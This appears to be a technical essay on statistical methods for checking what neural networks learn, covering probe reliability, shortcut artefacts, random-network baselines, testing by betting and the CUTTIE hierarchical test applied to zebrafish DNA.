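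*S²COPE* (2026) describes a model that puts candidate concepts into words. In a set of skin images, benign lesions often appear next to coloured calibration patches. Without any information about the patches, the model produced concepts such as "orange circular marker". The researchers used these concepts to filter out images with patches and then retrained a classifier. Before retraining, adding a patch to images of malignant lesions that the classifier had got right made it misclassify 74.9% of them. After retraining, the figure was still 59.9%. The researchers also used patch labels to choose which concepts to filter on, so only the discovery step was free of labels.

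Correcting a network usually requires such labels too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods, four of which required labels showing which images contained the artefact. An automated tool that groups images by their heat maps can supply these labels, but it performed poorly with complex features and when very few images broke the correlation.

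### Artefacts the network never learned

Even when researchers know which artefact to test for, a probe can flag one that the network doesn't use. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without one artefact, the dark circular edge of a microscope lens. They then added the artefact to test images, mostly of melanomas, so that its correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The network could not have learned to rely on the artefact, but the importance that linear probes assigned to it rose with the correlation, reaching 12% of the total for all concepts. This is probably because the probed layer contains information about melanoma, which is enough to predict the artefact in such a dataset.

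Their alternative, ICON, measures what share of a layer's variance each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class. If two concepts explain the same variance, ICON attributes it to the stronger one. In the last two layers of the clean network, ICON attributed less than 1% of the variance to the microscope artefact. In networks trained with the artefact, its share of the variance in the output increased with the networks' reliance on it, reaching as much as 43%.

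If "water" and "boat" were both on the list, ICON would attribute all of the water unit's variance to "water". If only "boat" were listed, it would get 64% of the variance, the square of the 0.8 correlation between boats and water, and the other 36% would remain unexplained. That remainder is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify water as the missing concept, and it could also mean that the layer encodes a listed concept non-linearly. Giving shared variance to the stronger concept reduces false alarms but could hide a weaker shortcut that the network uses.

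Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. ICON attributed the output mainly to sex, while a probe also flagged body mass index and other health measures. When the researchers retrained the network on a smaller sample in which sex no longer predicted drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's finding that the network relied mainly on sex, though the smaller sample may explain part of the fall.

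### Probes trained without the concept

A probe can also mistake an accompanying feature for the concept itself, as in the boat example. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how far such features alone can take a probe. They used a late layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden. For each object, they did the following:

1. They trained a standard probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
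2. They ran the probe on more images without the object until they had 50 that it wrongly classified as showing the object.
3. They trained a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from the original 50 negatives. None of its training images had the object's label.
4. They tested both probes on 100 new images with the object and 100 without it.

The standard probes had an average accuracy of 81%. The probes trained on false positives reached 74%, where chance is 50%. The directions of the two kinds of probe had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

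The accuracy is more convincing than the cosine similarity, because both probes use the same 50 negatives, which makes their directions similar. If all three groups of images were random samples from one population, two difference-of-means probes with shared negatives would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, since half of the random variation in each direction comes from the negatives. These were logistic probes, so 0.5 is only a rough guide, but it makes 0.62 much less striking.

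Backgrounds don't account for all of the 74%, either. The false positives for "dog" included other animals, and fur and legs are parts of a dog, so the second probe may have learned "animal". The direction would then be too broad, which is a different mistake from detecting grass. Broden also combines collections with different labels, so some of the false positives may contain the object.

Other evidence does suggest that the probes respond to backgrounds. The image generated to match the "boat" probe's direction contained a lot of water, and the one for "horse" contained grass or hay. The "building" probe often responded to the upper corners of photographs, probably because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

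A probe can pick up such features even when they don't improve its accuracy, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Suppose a layer has one feature for boats and one for water, with these values:

| Image | Boat feature | Water feature | Distance using boat only | Distance using both equally |
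|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Boat, no water | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| No boat, no water | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| No boat, water | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

The boat feature alone classifies every image correctly, with a margin of 1. Using both features equally gives the same accuracy and a margin of 1.41, so the maximum-margin probe gives water as much weight as boats. This happens because water and boats go together in the images nearest the boundary. The result is relevant to the ResNet50 probes because they separated their training images perfectly, and with enough training, logistic regression on such data approaches the maximum-margin solution.

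### Checking probes with masks

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures of whether a probe's direction matches its concept:

- **Hard accuracy** is the probe's accuracy after the background of each test image has been replaced with a random image that doesn't contain the concept.
- **The segmentation score** is the share of the probe's positive evidence that comes from the object. At each position in the layer's grid, they multiply the activations by the probe's weights and add them up, then calculate how much of the positive total lies inside the object's mask.
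- **Augmentation robustness** measures how little the probe's output changes when a change to the image leaves the concept in place. If v is the probe's direction, with length 1, and Δz is the resulting change in the activations, robustness is 1 minus the average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖. The changes were mirroring the image, removing its colour, adding noise and replacing the background.

They also trained the probes in other ways. A *segmentation probe* learns to predict which positions belong to the object, so features elsewhere in the picture don't help it. A *mixed probe* averages the directions of a standard probe and a segmentation probe. Any of these can also be *pooled* by using the same weight for a channel at every position. The table shows the averages over five repetitions.

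| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Standard, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.21 | 0.97 |

Pooling is the easiest improvement, since it needs no masks and raises both kinds of accuracy for all three probes. The pooled mixed probe is a good compromise if masks are available. But no probe does well on new backgrounds. The best hard accuracy is 60.7%, and chance is 50%.

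Some of that drop may come from the test, because objects pasted onto random scenes look unnatural and accuracy depends on a threshold set with ordinary images. If a probe adds up evidence from a boat and from water, a boat on a city street may score below the threshold but still higher than the street alone. An AUC on the same images would show whether images with the boat tend to score higher than those without it.

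The other two measures are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. Some of the objects fill only a small part of the picture and a late layer's grid is coarse, which can lower the segmentation score, so 0.16 is not necessarily poor. Robustness, by contrast, can be high even for a random direction, which would score about 0.997 in a layer with about 100,000 activations because it is nearly perpendicular to almost any change. High robustness is therefore meaningful only for a probe that also detects the concept.

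INVERT and TCAV don't need segmentation masks, but masks can be used to check their results. Image changes that need no masks, such as mirroring, can't replace this check, because a mirrored boat is still on the water. The same check would work for INVERT's labels. If someone cut out the boats and pasted them onto random images without boats, 10% of those images would contain water. The water unit would then be active on 10% of the images with boats and 10% of those without, so its AUC for "boat" would fall from 0.90 to 0.5. This check needs far fewer masks than Network Dissection, perhaps 100 per concept, but neither can detect a misleading feature on the object itself.

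### Breaking the correlation

Another approach is to separate the directions of concepts that occur together. In CelebA, "beard" and "necktie" both appear mostly in pictures of men, so their CAVs point in similar directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, train many CAVs together and penalise overlap between them. The CAVs became almost perpendicular, while their AUCs fell only slightly. This is more evidence that the AUC is a poor guide to which direction is right. But perpendicular directions aren't necessarily right either, since concepts such as "beard" and "mustache" may share real visual features.

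Changing the probe's training data addresses the cause more directly. Klein tested this on two language models, using text in which a second attribute, the *nuisance*, went with the concept 90% of the time. One set of probes learned to distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses', with gender as the nuisance. For one of the models, 65 of 70 probes had AUCs statistically equivalent to the best, 0.998. Klein then changed only the names, pronouns and other gendered words in the biographies. This moved the score by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores, depending on which of the 65 probes was used.

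The nuisance can be unrelated to the concept outside the training data. Writing in the first person is about equally common in positive and negative product reviews. When Klein selected training reviews so that first-person writing correlated with negative ones, the probes learned to use it. When the selection removed the correlation, the average shift mostly disappeared. The shift remained larger for restaurant reviews, where probes for opinions about the service still responded to opinions about the food, and the layer's directions for the two concepts were similar.

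If balanced training data isn't available, Klein recommends choosing the probe that works best on examples where the concept and the nuisance disagree, such as male nurses and female surgeons. For one model, this reduced the average effect of gender edits from 22% of the gap to 13%, and the AUC fell by only 0.001. When the candidates included probes trained after removing the gender direction from the activations, the effect fell to 3%. These steps require labels for the nuisance.

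## Comparing trained networks with untrained ones

A unit in a network with random weights can also separate a concept. An untrained convolutional channel still applies a filter to every image, and a random filter might happen to respond to blue. Photographs of the sea contain more blue than most, so the unit's AUC for "ocean" would be above 0.5, and with enough photographs the p-value would be tiny. The test would correctly show that the unit's activations differ with and without the ocean, but training would not have caused that difference.

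A Bonferroni correction or held-out photographs wouldn't change this result. Both guard against matches that disappear on new data, but the blue filter would still match the ocean on new photographs.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analyses of the time found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional content, because they did not correct for the large number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to have no relevant mechanism.

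The researchers tested BERT, a language model, with random weights, so it had learned nothing about sentiment. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each layer's activations over the words in each sentence. They then reduced each layer to its principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, and correlated each component with whether the review was positive. Some of these correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe trained on a layer's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

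The researchers call this the easy case because a multiple-testing correction would remove it. That is true of the correlations, which are weak and which they deliberately left uncorrected, but less clearly true of the probe. Even in a random BERT, every word has its own fixed vector, so a sentence's average vector retains some information about its words. A probe can learn that "awful" moves the average one way and "superb" another. The probe's result is closer to what they call the hard case, where an effect is large relative to chance but not relative to a random network.

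### A p-value from random networks

Their remedy is to run the same analysis on B copies of the network with random weights and count how many score at least as high as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks with at least the same score) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe on the trained network has an accuracy of 80%, and B, the number of random networks, is 99. If six of the random networks reach 80%, p is (6 + 1)/100, or 0.07, where the added 1 counts the trained network. If none does, p is 0.01. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the accuracy ranking, so it would land in the top five 5% of the time.

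The test is valid for any number B of random networks, but p can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1). With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 0.048. Testing 512 units separately at the 0.05 level with a Bonferroni correction would require at least 10,239 random networks.

The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks:

| What the probe predicts | Trained network | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
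|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | Far better, even before the first layer | Significantly better by the final layers |

The sentiment result undermines the usual argument that better-than-chance performance is evidence that a network learned something. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and more sentences or a better probe might have made that advantage significant.

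Parts of speech are easy to predict from a random network because many words nearly always have the same one. "The" is a determiner wherever it appears, so a probe only has to recognise the word. The middle layers of the trained BERT did better than that, presumably by using context.

For the place names, the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where R² is the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe predicts. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations because the random networks' scores varied so little. A modest effect can therefore be highly statistically significant in this test too.

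### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. They had a language model describe when each of 100 features per autoencoder was active. They then gave the language model passages with some words marked, and it used the description to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. They scored these judgements by AUC.

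The AUCs for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest. As a control, the researchers took the trained model and replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared. This version scored near chance, which suggests that the descriptions work on a random model because each word still has a consistent vector. Multiplying these vectors by random weights scrambles them, but the same word still produces a recognisable pattern that an autoencoder can find.

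In random models, each feature tended to respond to one word or a few, while in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A description like "active on the word 'dog'" is accurate and gets a high score, but it reveals little about what the model learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't evidence that autoencoders find more in trained models, not that they find nothing more.

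*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a smaller comparison, using scores closer to INVERT's. It builds features from a few of a language model's dimensions and scores them by AUC. Trained models scored higher than random ones, with 0.80 versus 0.61 for Qwen 3.5-4B, 0.76 versus 0.60 for Gemma 3-4B, and 0.84 versus 0.68 for Mistral 7B. In the random Mistral, 11 of 175 features reached 0.75, the cut-off for counting a feature as discoverable, while none did in the random Qwen or Gemma. An unsupervised search of the random Mistral also returned one feature, for the words "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", which have nothing obvious in common.

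So the right baseline for these AUCs is 0.60 to 0.68, not 0.5. But the comparison used only one random network per model (B = 1), so the p-value can't go below 0.5. The similar gap in all three models is better evidence than the gap in any one model.

### Choosing what to randomise

Randomising every weight removes everything that training contributed, while other baselines remove only part of it. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the later layers, as in the experiment with place names, shows what training the later layers adds. Rotating a trained layer, as Network Dissection did, tests whether concepts align with individual units more than with other directions in the layer.

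Snapshots from early in training can show when a concept appears. In an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, Bau and colleagues found that units for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the 2.4 million photographs. They didn't use the snapshots to test individual labels.

Another approach is to keep the trained network and randomise part of the sparse autoencoder used to study it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) freezes parts of the autoencoder at random values and trains the rest. When probes used the five best features for a concept, these partly random autoencoders were only 3% to 8% behind fully trained ones. This result casts doubt on what the autoencoder learned, but not on what the language model learned.

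### Physics networks and the Burgers equation

*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar, 2026) uses a null that is harder to beat than random weights alone. The researchers studied physics-informed networks, which take a position and a time and return the solution of a differential equation, such as the temperature along a rod. Training penalises the network for violating the equation. The concepts are quantities that vary over space and time, not yes-or-no labels, and the researchers computed them from separate reference solutions.

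For each equation, the null networks were five untrained networks and 15 or 18 networks trained on other problems. The trained network's score had to exceed the 95th percentile of the null networks' scores. A score can pass even if one of the 20 or 23 null networks scores higher. The formula above then gives a p-value of 0.08 to 0.10, so the rule is a little looser than a 0.05 significance threshold.

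They rejected the more obvious null, which shuffled a concept's values across the grid of positions and times, because every concept passed it by more than five standard deviations. Shuffling makes neighbouring points unrelated, while real activations and physical quantities both change gradually. With 4,000 independent points, a correlation of 0.1 would be about six standard deviations from zero. But two unrelated smooth curves can easily have a correlation of 0.1, since they contain far fewer than 4,000 independent values.

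The main result concerns the Burgers equation, a simple model of a fluid in which shocks can form. One of its terms describes diffusion, the smoothing-out of sharp differences. The abstract and the introduction give different figures for how well a probe recovers this term from the last hidden layer, because they refer to different starting states of the fluid:

| Starting state | Where the figures appear | Error of the network's solution | R², trained network | R², 95th percentile of null networks |
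|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | Introduction | 12.6% | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Gaussian bump | Abstract | 1.4% | 0.99 | 0.15 |

The researchers used the sine wave while developing the method. The Gaussian bump was one of three new problems in a later test, and they fixed five predictions for that test before training the networks. All five held, and 23 of the 24 individual comparisons passed. The second row is therefore stronger evidence. Its higher R² may also reflect the more accurate solution.

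Patil and colleagues conclude that trained networks encode the terms of their own equation, but the comparison supports a slightly narrower claim. The null networks for the Gaussian bump included the three trained on the sine wave, which obeys the same equation. At least one of those three must have scored no higher than 0.15, or the 95th percentile would have been higher. So a network that has learned the Burgers equation from one starting state seems to encode the diffusion term as it appears in its own solution, and doesn't necessarily encode the term for another starting state.

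The hidden layer seems to contain more information about the term than the probe could work out from the network's output. A formula using only position, time and that output reached an R² of 0.36, far below 0.99.

Heat flow gave the opposite result. Its solution is a smooth bump that flattens out, and probes recovered the solution and its derivatives almost perfectly from every network, trained or not. The trained network had an error of just 0.1%, so it had certainly learned the solution, but it failed to beat the null because probes on the null networks were already almost perfect. Across the six development problems, probes beat the null for 16 of 25 concepts.

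### When a random network really does separate a concept

A random network's score is not necessarily an artefact. If one of its units reliably responds more to faces than to other things, that unit does separate faces, even without training.

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, argue that untrained networks contain units that respond selectively to faces. They tested the last convolutional layer of 100 AlexNets with random weights, counting each position in each channel as a unit. Using the rank-sum test (also called the Mann–Whitney test), they found that an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in each network responded more strongly to faces at p < 0.001. They didn't correct for multiple comparisons, but chance alone would produce only about 22 such units. The units also responded more strongly to faces that the researchers hadn't used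 to find them, with an effect equivalent to an AUC of at least 0.73, and less strongly to scrambled faces.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, dispute this. They required a much larger difference, equivalent to a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹, and checked the units on a separate set of images. All 36 trained networks had units that met these criteria for faces, bodies or scenes, but none of the 20 untrained ones did. With a looser threshold, some units in untrained networks qualified, but their preferences didn't consistently hold on the separate images.

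The stricter threshold explains why one group found units and the other didn't, but not why they disagree about new images. Either way, training makes the preference for faces much stronger and more dependable. A weak preference in an untrained network is still plausible, since faces share a rough layout of light and dark that some random combination of filters could pick up.

The Mann–Whitney test checks whether a unit separates a concept at all, while the random-network test checks whether it does so better than an untrained network would. Someone checking whether a network relies on watermarks mainly needs the Mann–Whitney test, along with evidence that the output uses the unit, because a unit that happened to detect watermarks from its initial weights would do as much harm as one that learned to. Someone who claims that a network has learned the concept of a truck needs the random-network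 test.

### The missing test for INVERT

Nobody appears to have run a random-network test on INVERT's labels. The experiments that Bykov and colleagues report use only trained networks.

The test would take fairly little computation because nothing needs training. One could create 99 copies of ResNet18 with random weights, run the 50,000 ImageNet photographs through each, and repeat the label search for the 512 units in the average-pooling layer. Choosing what to compare is harder, because Neuron 88 in the trained network has no counterpart in a random one. A strict solution is to record the highest AUC that any unit reaches in each random network. A trained unit's label would then be significant at the 0.05 level if at most four of the 99 random networks contained a unit with an AUC at least as high. This would also correct for having searched through all 512 units.

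Comparing against random networks would probably give a higher threshold than the AUC of 0.72 that a Bonferroni correction requires for a single ImageNet class across 512 units. That threshold is for units whose activations are unrelated to the photographs, but random filters respond to colour, brightness and texture, which are enough to tell some classes apart. For example, a random unit that responds to orange could have a high AUC for "goldfish". The labels with AUCs above 0.95 may well exceed the higher threshold, but without the comparison it's hard to say how many of the others reflect anything the network learned.

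## CUTTIE: testing groups of units down a tree

A layer may contain dozens of units that separate trucks from everything else, and each could do so better than chance and better than an untrained network. But someone choosing which units to study needs to know whether a unit carries information about the outcome that the rest of the layer doesn't. The outcome can be a concept label, a measured quantity or the network's own prediction.

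### Conditional independence

X and Y are *conditionally independent* given Z if, once we know Z, learning one of them gives us no more information about the other. In symbols, P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z).

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) gives the example of a network whose "dog" predictions depend on sticks only because pictures with sticks also tend to show tails and paws. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 1,000 photographs. Each cell gives the share that the network calls "dog".

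| | Stick | No stick |
|---|---|---|
| Tail | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| No tail | 6 of 60 (10%) | 54 of 540 (10%) |
| All photographs | 166 of 260 (64%) | 214 of 740 (29%) |

Overall, the network predicts "dog" more than twice as often when there is a stick. But the stick makes no difference among photographs with a tail, or among those without one. The prediction therefore depends on "stick" but is conditionally independent of it given "tail".

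Splitting the data like this works if the third thing takes only a few values, but the other units in a layer take continuous values, so hardly any two inputs match on all of them. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that if a test keeps its false rejection rate at 5% for every possible continuous distribution, it can't detect any real dependence more than 5% of the time. This is because Z could contain a hidden copy of X. If X is 7 and Z is 0.5312, changing Z to 0.53120000007 stores X in its last digit. Y might then depend only on Z, but the data would look almost exactly as if Y depended on X directly. Every useful test therefore has to assume something about the data.

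### Betting against a concept

Teneggi and Sulam test whether a classifier's prediction depends on a concept. They use CLIP and similar models. A word's list of numbers serves as the concept's direction, and how well an image's list matches it gives the amount of that concept in the image. They test three null hypotheses:

- **Global:** across all images, the prediction is independent of the concept.
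- **Global conditional:** the prediction is independent of the concept given the other concepts on the user's list.
- **Local:** for one image, suppose we already know the amounts of a few other concepts. Learning the amount of this one doesn't change the distribution of likely predictions.

CUTTIE tests these hypotheses by betting instead of computing p-values. In *Testing by betting*, Shafer (2021) proposes measuring the evidence against a null hypothesis by how much someone multiplies their money when betting against it. Multiplying it by 5 might merit attention, and by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. The bettor has to declare each bet before seeing the outcome.

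For the global conditional hypothesis, the game works as follows:

1. The bettor starts with $1.
2. Using only earlier images, the bettor chooses a stake and a rule for judging how well an amount of the concept fits a prediction.
3. A new image arrives with its prediction and its concept amounts. The computer also draws a substitute amount for the tested concept, one that is plausible given the other concepts, without looking at the prediction.
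4. The bettor wins if the real amount fits the prediction better than the substitute does, and loses if it fits worse.
5. The bettor repeats steps 2 to 4, and rejects the null hypothesis on reaching $20.

Each round multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + vκ, where v is the share staked and κ is a payoff between −1 and 1. With a stake of 0.5 and payoffs of 0.4 or −0.4, the money is multiplied by 1.2 after a win and 0.8 after a loss. If the concept adds nothing, the real amount and the substitute are interchangeable, so wins and losses are equally likely and the expected total stays at $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If the concept matters, a good rule wins more often than it loses, and 17 straight wins of this size would take the total past $20.

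This guarantee holds however long the game lasts. But a test that recomputed an ordinary p-value after every few images and stopped as soon as it fell below 0.05 would falsely reject more than 5% of the time. Betting also saves computation, because it needs only one substitute per image and can stop early.

Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly the bettor reaches the target. The ranking is informative, but speed also depends on the betting rule and the amount of data. In a simulation with a known conditional dependence, a simple type of betting rule almost never detected it, while a more flexible one did. In another simulation, a network counted coloured digits, and tests on only 100 images ranked an irrelevant digit above a relevant one.

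To correct for testing many concepts, Teneggi and Sulam control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of rejections that are false. This is less strict than controlling the family-wise error rate. With 20 concepts and a 5% rate, the first concept rejected has to reach $400, the second $200, the third $133, and so on down to $20 for the last. The rule rests on a result in Wang and Ramdas's *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020), which holds however the tests depend on one another. This matters because all the concepts come from the same images. But Teneggi and Sulam's version can miss real effects. If all 20 concepts reached exactly $100, Wang and Ramdas's own procedure would reject all 20 null hypotheses, because each total exceeds $20. Teneggi and Sulam's would reject none, because no concept reaches $400.

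### Animals, birds and Imagenette

Teneggi and Sulam tried the tests on eight vision-language models. For each of ten animal species, they tested ten attributes the species has and ten it lacks, then checked how many of the ten top-ranked attributes the species has. The average share was 0.65 for the global test and 0.57 for the conditional one. A comparison method that fits a linear model to the concepts scored 0.53. Picking ten attributes at random would give 0.50, so only the global test does much better than guessing. The benchmark is imperfect because an attribute that an animal lacks may still matter to the prediction. For example, a classifier can use the absence of stripes as evidence against "zebra".

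The local test did much better on bird photographs, with an F1 score of 0.93 when it took one or two other concepts into account and 0.88 when it took four. F1 combines the share of detected concepts that are present in the photograph with the share of present concepts that the test detects. This task was easier because the present concepts were the seven most distinctive of the bird's species, and the test used human labels instead of CLIP's estimates.

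Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, has no concept labels, so Teneggi and Sulam measured only how well the eight models' rankings agreed. Average agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.51 for the global test, 0.54 for the conditional test and 0.45 for the linear model. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because models trained on similar captions may make the same mistakes.

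Rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't prove that the classifier uses the concept, because the concept could be correlated with something the classifier uses that isn't on the list. Rane and colleagues address one version of this problem in a network that estimates people's ages from brain scans. Anything that changes with age will be related to the predictions, even if the network never uses it. They therefore test whether the prediction depends on a concept given the person's true age and the other selected concepts.

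### How CUTTIE builds and tests the tree

Teneggi and Sulam's method doesn't locate the units that carry the information. *CUTTIE*, short for Cluster-tree Unit Top-down Testing of Independence with Error control, does. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing*, which criticised INVERT's uncorrected p-values, introduced it in October 2026. For one layer of a trained network, it works as follows:

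1. Give every unit a score on every input, such as its activation.
2. On one sample of inputs, group units whose scores are strongly correlated, then group the groups, until a single tree covers the layer. The whole layer is at the top and single units are at the bottom.
3. On a separate sample, test whether the layer as a whole carries information about the outcome.
4. If the test rejects, move down to the two clusters below. Test whether each carries information about the outcome that the rest of the layer doesn't.
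5. Continue down each branch for as long as the tests reject.

The approach comes from statistics. *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables* (Mandozzi and Bühlmann, 2013) used it for linear models, building on a scheme Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2008. CUTTIE applies it to network units and replaces the linear-model test with a conditional independence test.

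For a cluster C with |C| units in a layer of M units, the adjusted p-value is

p × M / |C|

and CUTTIE rejects if this is at most 0.05. In a layer of 128 units, a cluster of 16 therefore has to reach 0.05/8, and a single unit has to reach 0.05/128. The table follows one branch with hypothetical p-values, leaving out some of the steps.

| Units in cluster | p-value needed | p-value found | Adjusted p-value | Rejected? |
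|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| 16 | 0.00625 | 0.002 | 0.016 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00078 | 0.0005 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.00039 | 0.004 | 0.51 | No |

On this branch, the procedure narrows the information down to a pair of units but can't attribute it to either one.

CUTTIE tests a single unit at the same threshold as a Bonferroni correction for 128 units would, although the tree contains 255 clusters. This correction is sufficient because CUTTIE tests from the top of the tree down. Call a cluster *null* if it carries no extra information. CUTTIE can't reject any null cluster unless it rejects the highest null cluster on that branch. These highest null clusters don't overlap, so together they contain at most 128 units, and their thresholds add up to at most 0.05. If there were two of them, with 64 and 16 units, the probability of a false rejection would be at most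 0.025 + 0.00625, or about 0.031.

This argument holds only if the tree does not depend on the test sample. Clusters formed from the units most related to the outcome in that sample would have p-values that are too small, as INVERT's best labels do. Any tree built without the test sample gives valid error control, and a poor one only makes real effects harder to find.

### Correlating what is left over

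CUTTIE uses Shah and Peters's test, the *generalised covariance measure*. For a single unit, it predicts both the outcome and the unit's score from the other units' scores. Each prediction leaves an error, or *residual*. If the outcome tends to be higher than predicted when the unit's score is higher than predicted, the unit carries extra information. For a cluster, CUTTIE takes the strongest such relation among its units and compares it with the strongest that chance would produce.

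The test relies on good predictions. If the other units explain both the unit and the outcome, but the regressions miss part of that relationship, both residuals will contain the missing part and the test may falsely reject. Shah and Peters showed that moderately accurate regressions are enough. Roughly, if the variables have a variance of 1 and there are 10,000 inputs, the mean squared gap between each regression and the best possible prediction should be well below 0.01.

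The test can also miss real dependence. If a unit's extra activation is associated with a higher outcome on half of the inputs and an outcome lower by the same amount on the other half, the two effects cancel and the residuals are uncorrelated.

### Activation and relevance

The procedure can use two kinds of scores. An *activation score* is the unit's strongest response anywhere in the input. A *relevance score* reflects how much the unit contributed to the network's output for one class. It is calculated by working backwards through the layers and dividing that output among the units.

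In both cases, the outcome is the measured value, not the network's prediction. With activation scores, a rejection means a cluster carries extra information about the outcome, whether or not the network uses it. With relevance scores, a rejection means the network uses the cluster differently for different classes, and these differences carry information about the outcome. A unit the network relies on by mistake may have high relevance without carrying any information about the outcome.

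The CUTTIE paper tested this distinction in a simulation with 32 units, each detecting one short DNA pattern. The simulation specified which patterns affected the outcome and which units the network used.

| Units | Pattern affects outcome | Network uses unit | Detected by activation | Detected by relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9–16 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 17–24 | No | Yes | No | No |
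| 25–32 | No | No | No | No |

The experiment used 200 repetitions for each setting, with between 200 and 4,000 DNA sequences. The family-wise error rate stayed close to 5% throughout, and the procedure found nearly all the informative units and clusters once there were 2,000 sequences. Choosing the units with the largest average scores picked at least one wrong unit in almost every repetition.

In a harder version, some irrelevant patterns had a correlation of 0.5 with relevant ones. With enough data, a test that ignored the other units falsely rejected in nearly every repetition, while CUTTIE's error rate stayed near 5%. With relevance scores, CUTTIE also detected four units whose patterns had no effect on the outcome. Each was a proxy for a relevant unit that was missing from the tree because the network didn't use it. These rejections were correct, because the four units carried information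 that the remaining units lacked, but a user could easily conclude that their patterns affect the outcome.

The simulation suits the method because the simulated outcome is a simple sum of patterns and the method uses linear regressions. It shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it is weaker evidence about trained networks, where units often depend on one another non-linearly.

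### Zebrafish DNA

The researchers then applied CUTTIE to a network that takes 512 letters of zebrafish DNA as input and predicts how accessible that stretch is in each of 12 cell types. Accessible DNA is open to proteins that switch genes on or off. The concepts here are *motifs*, short DNA patterns that these proteins recognise. Motifs are hard to spot in a heat map, so a short list of units to study is especially useful.

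CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 units in the five convolutional layers, using relevance scores and 18,000 stretches of DNA. The researchers tested each layer at a level of 0.005, so the family-wise error rate over all five is at most 0.025. They used half of each layer's level to find units that distinguish among the 12 cell types, and the other half to find which cell types those units distinguish. A single unit in the 128-unit first layer therefore needed a p-value of about 0.00002.

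They matched the patterns that the selected units detect to a database of known motifs. Several first-layer units matched motifs of proteins with known roles in the relevant cell types, such as GATA2 in endoderm, the tissue that forms the gut. This is encouraging because the network had no motif information during training. But the error control covers only the choice of units. The matching step reports the closest of 1,019 motifs for each pattern, so some plausible matches are likely to occur by chance.

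The p-values may be somewhat too small. The test treats the 18,000 stretches as independent, but they all come from two chromosomes, and neighbouring stretches may have similar accessibility. The researchers also used those chromosomes to decide which version of the network to keep, so the test data weren't completely new. They don't report how many units CUTTIE would select in an untrained network, so some of the 112 units might carry information even without training.

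### When good units go undetected

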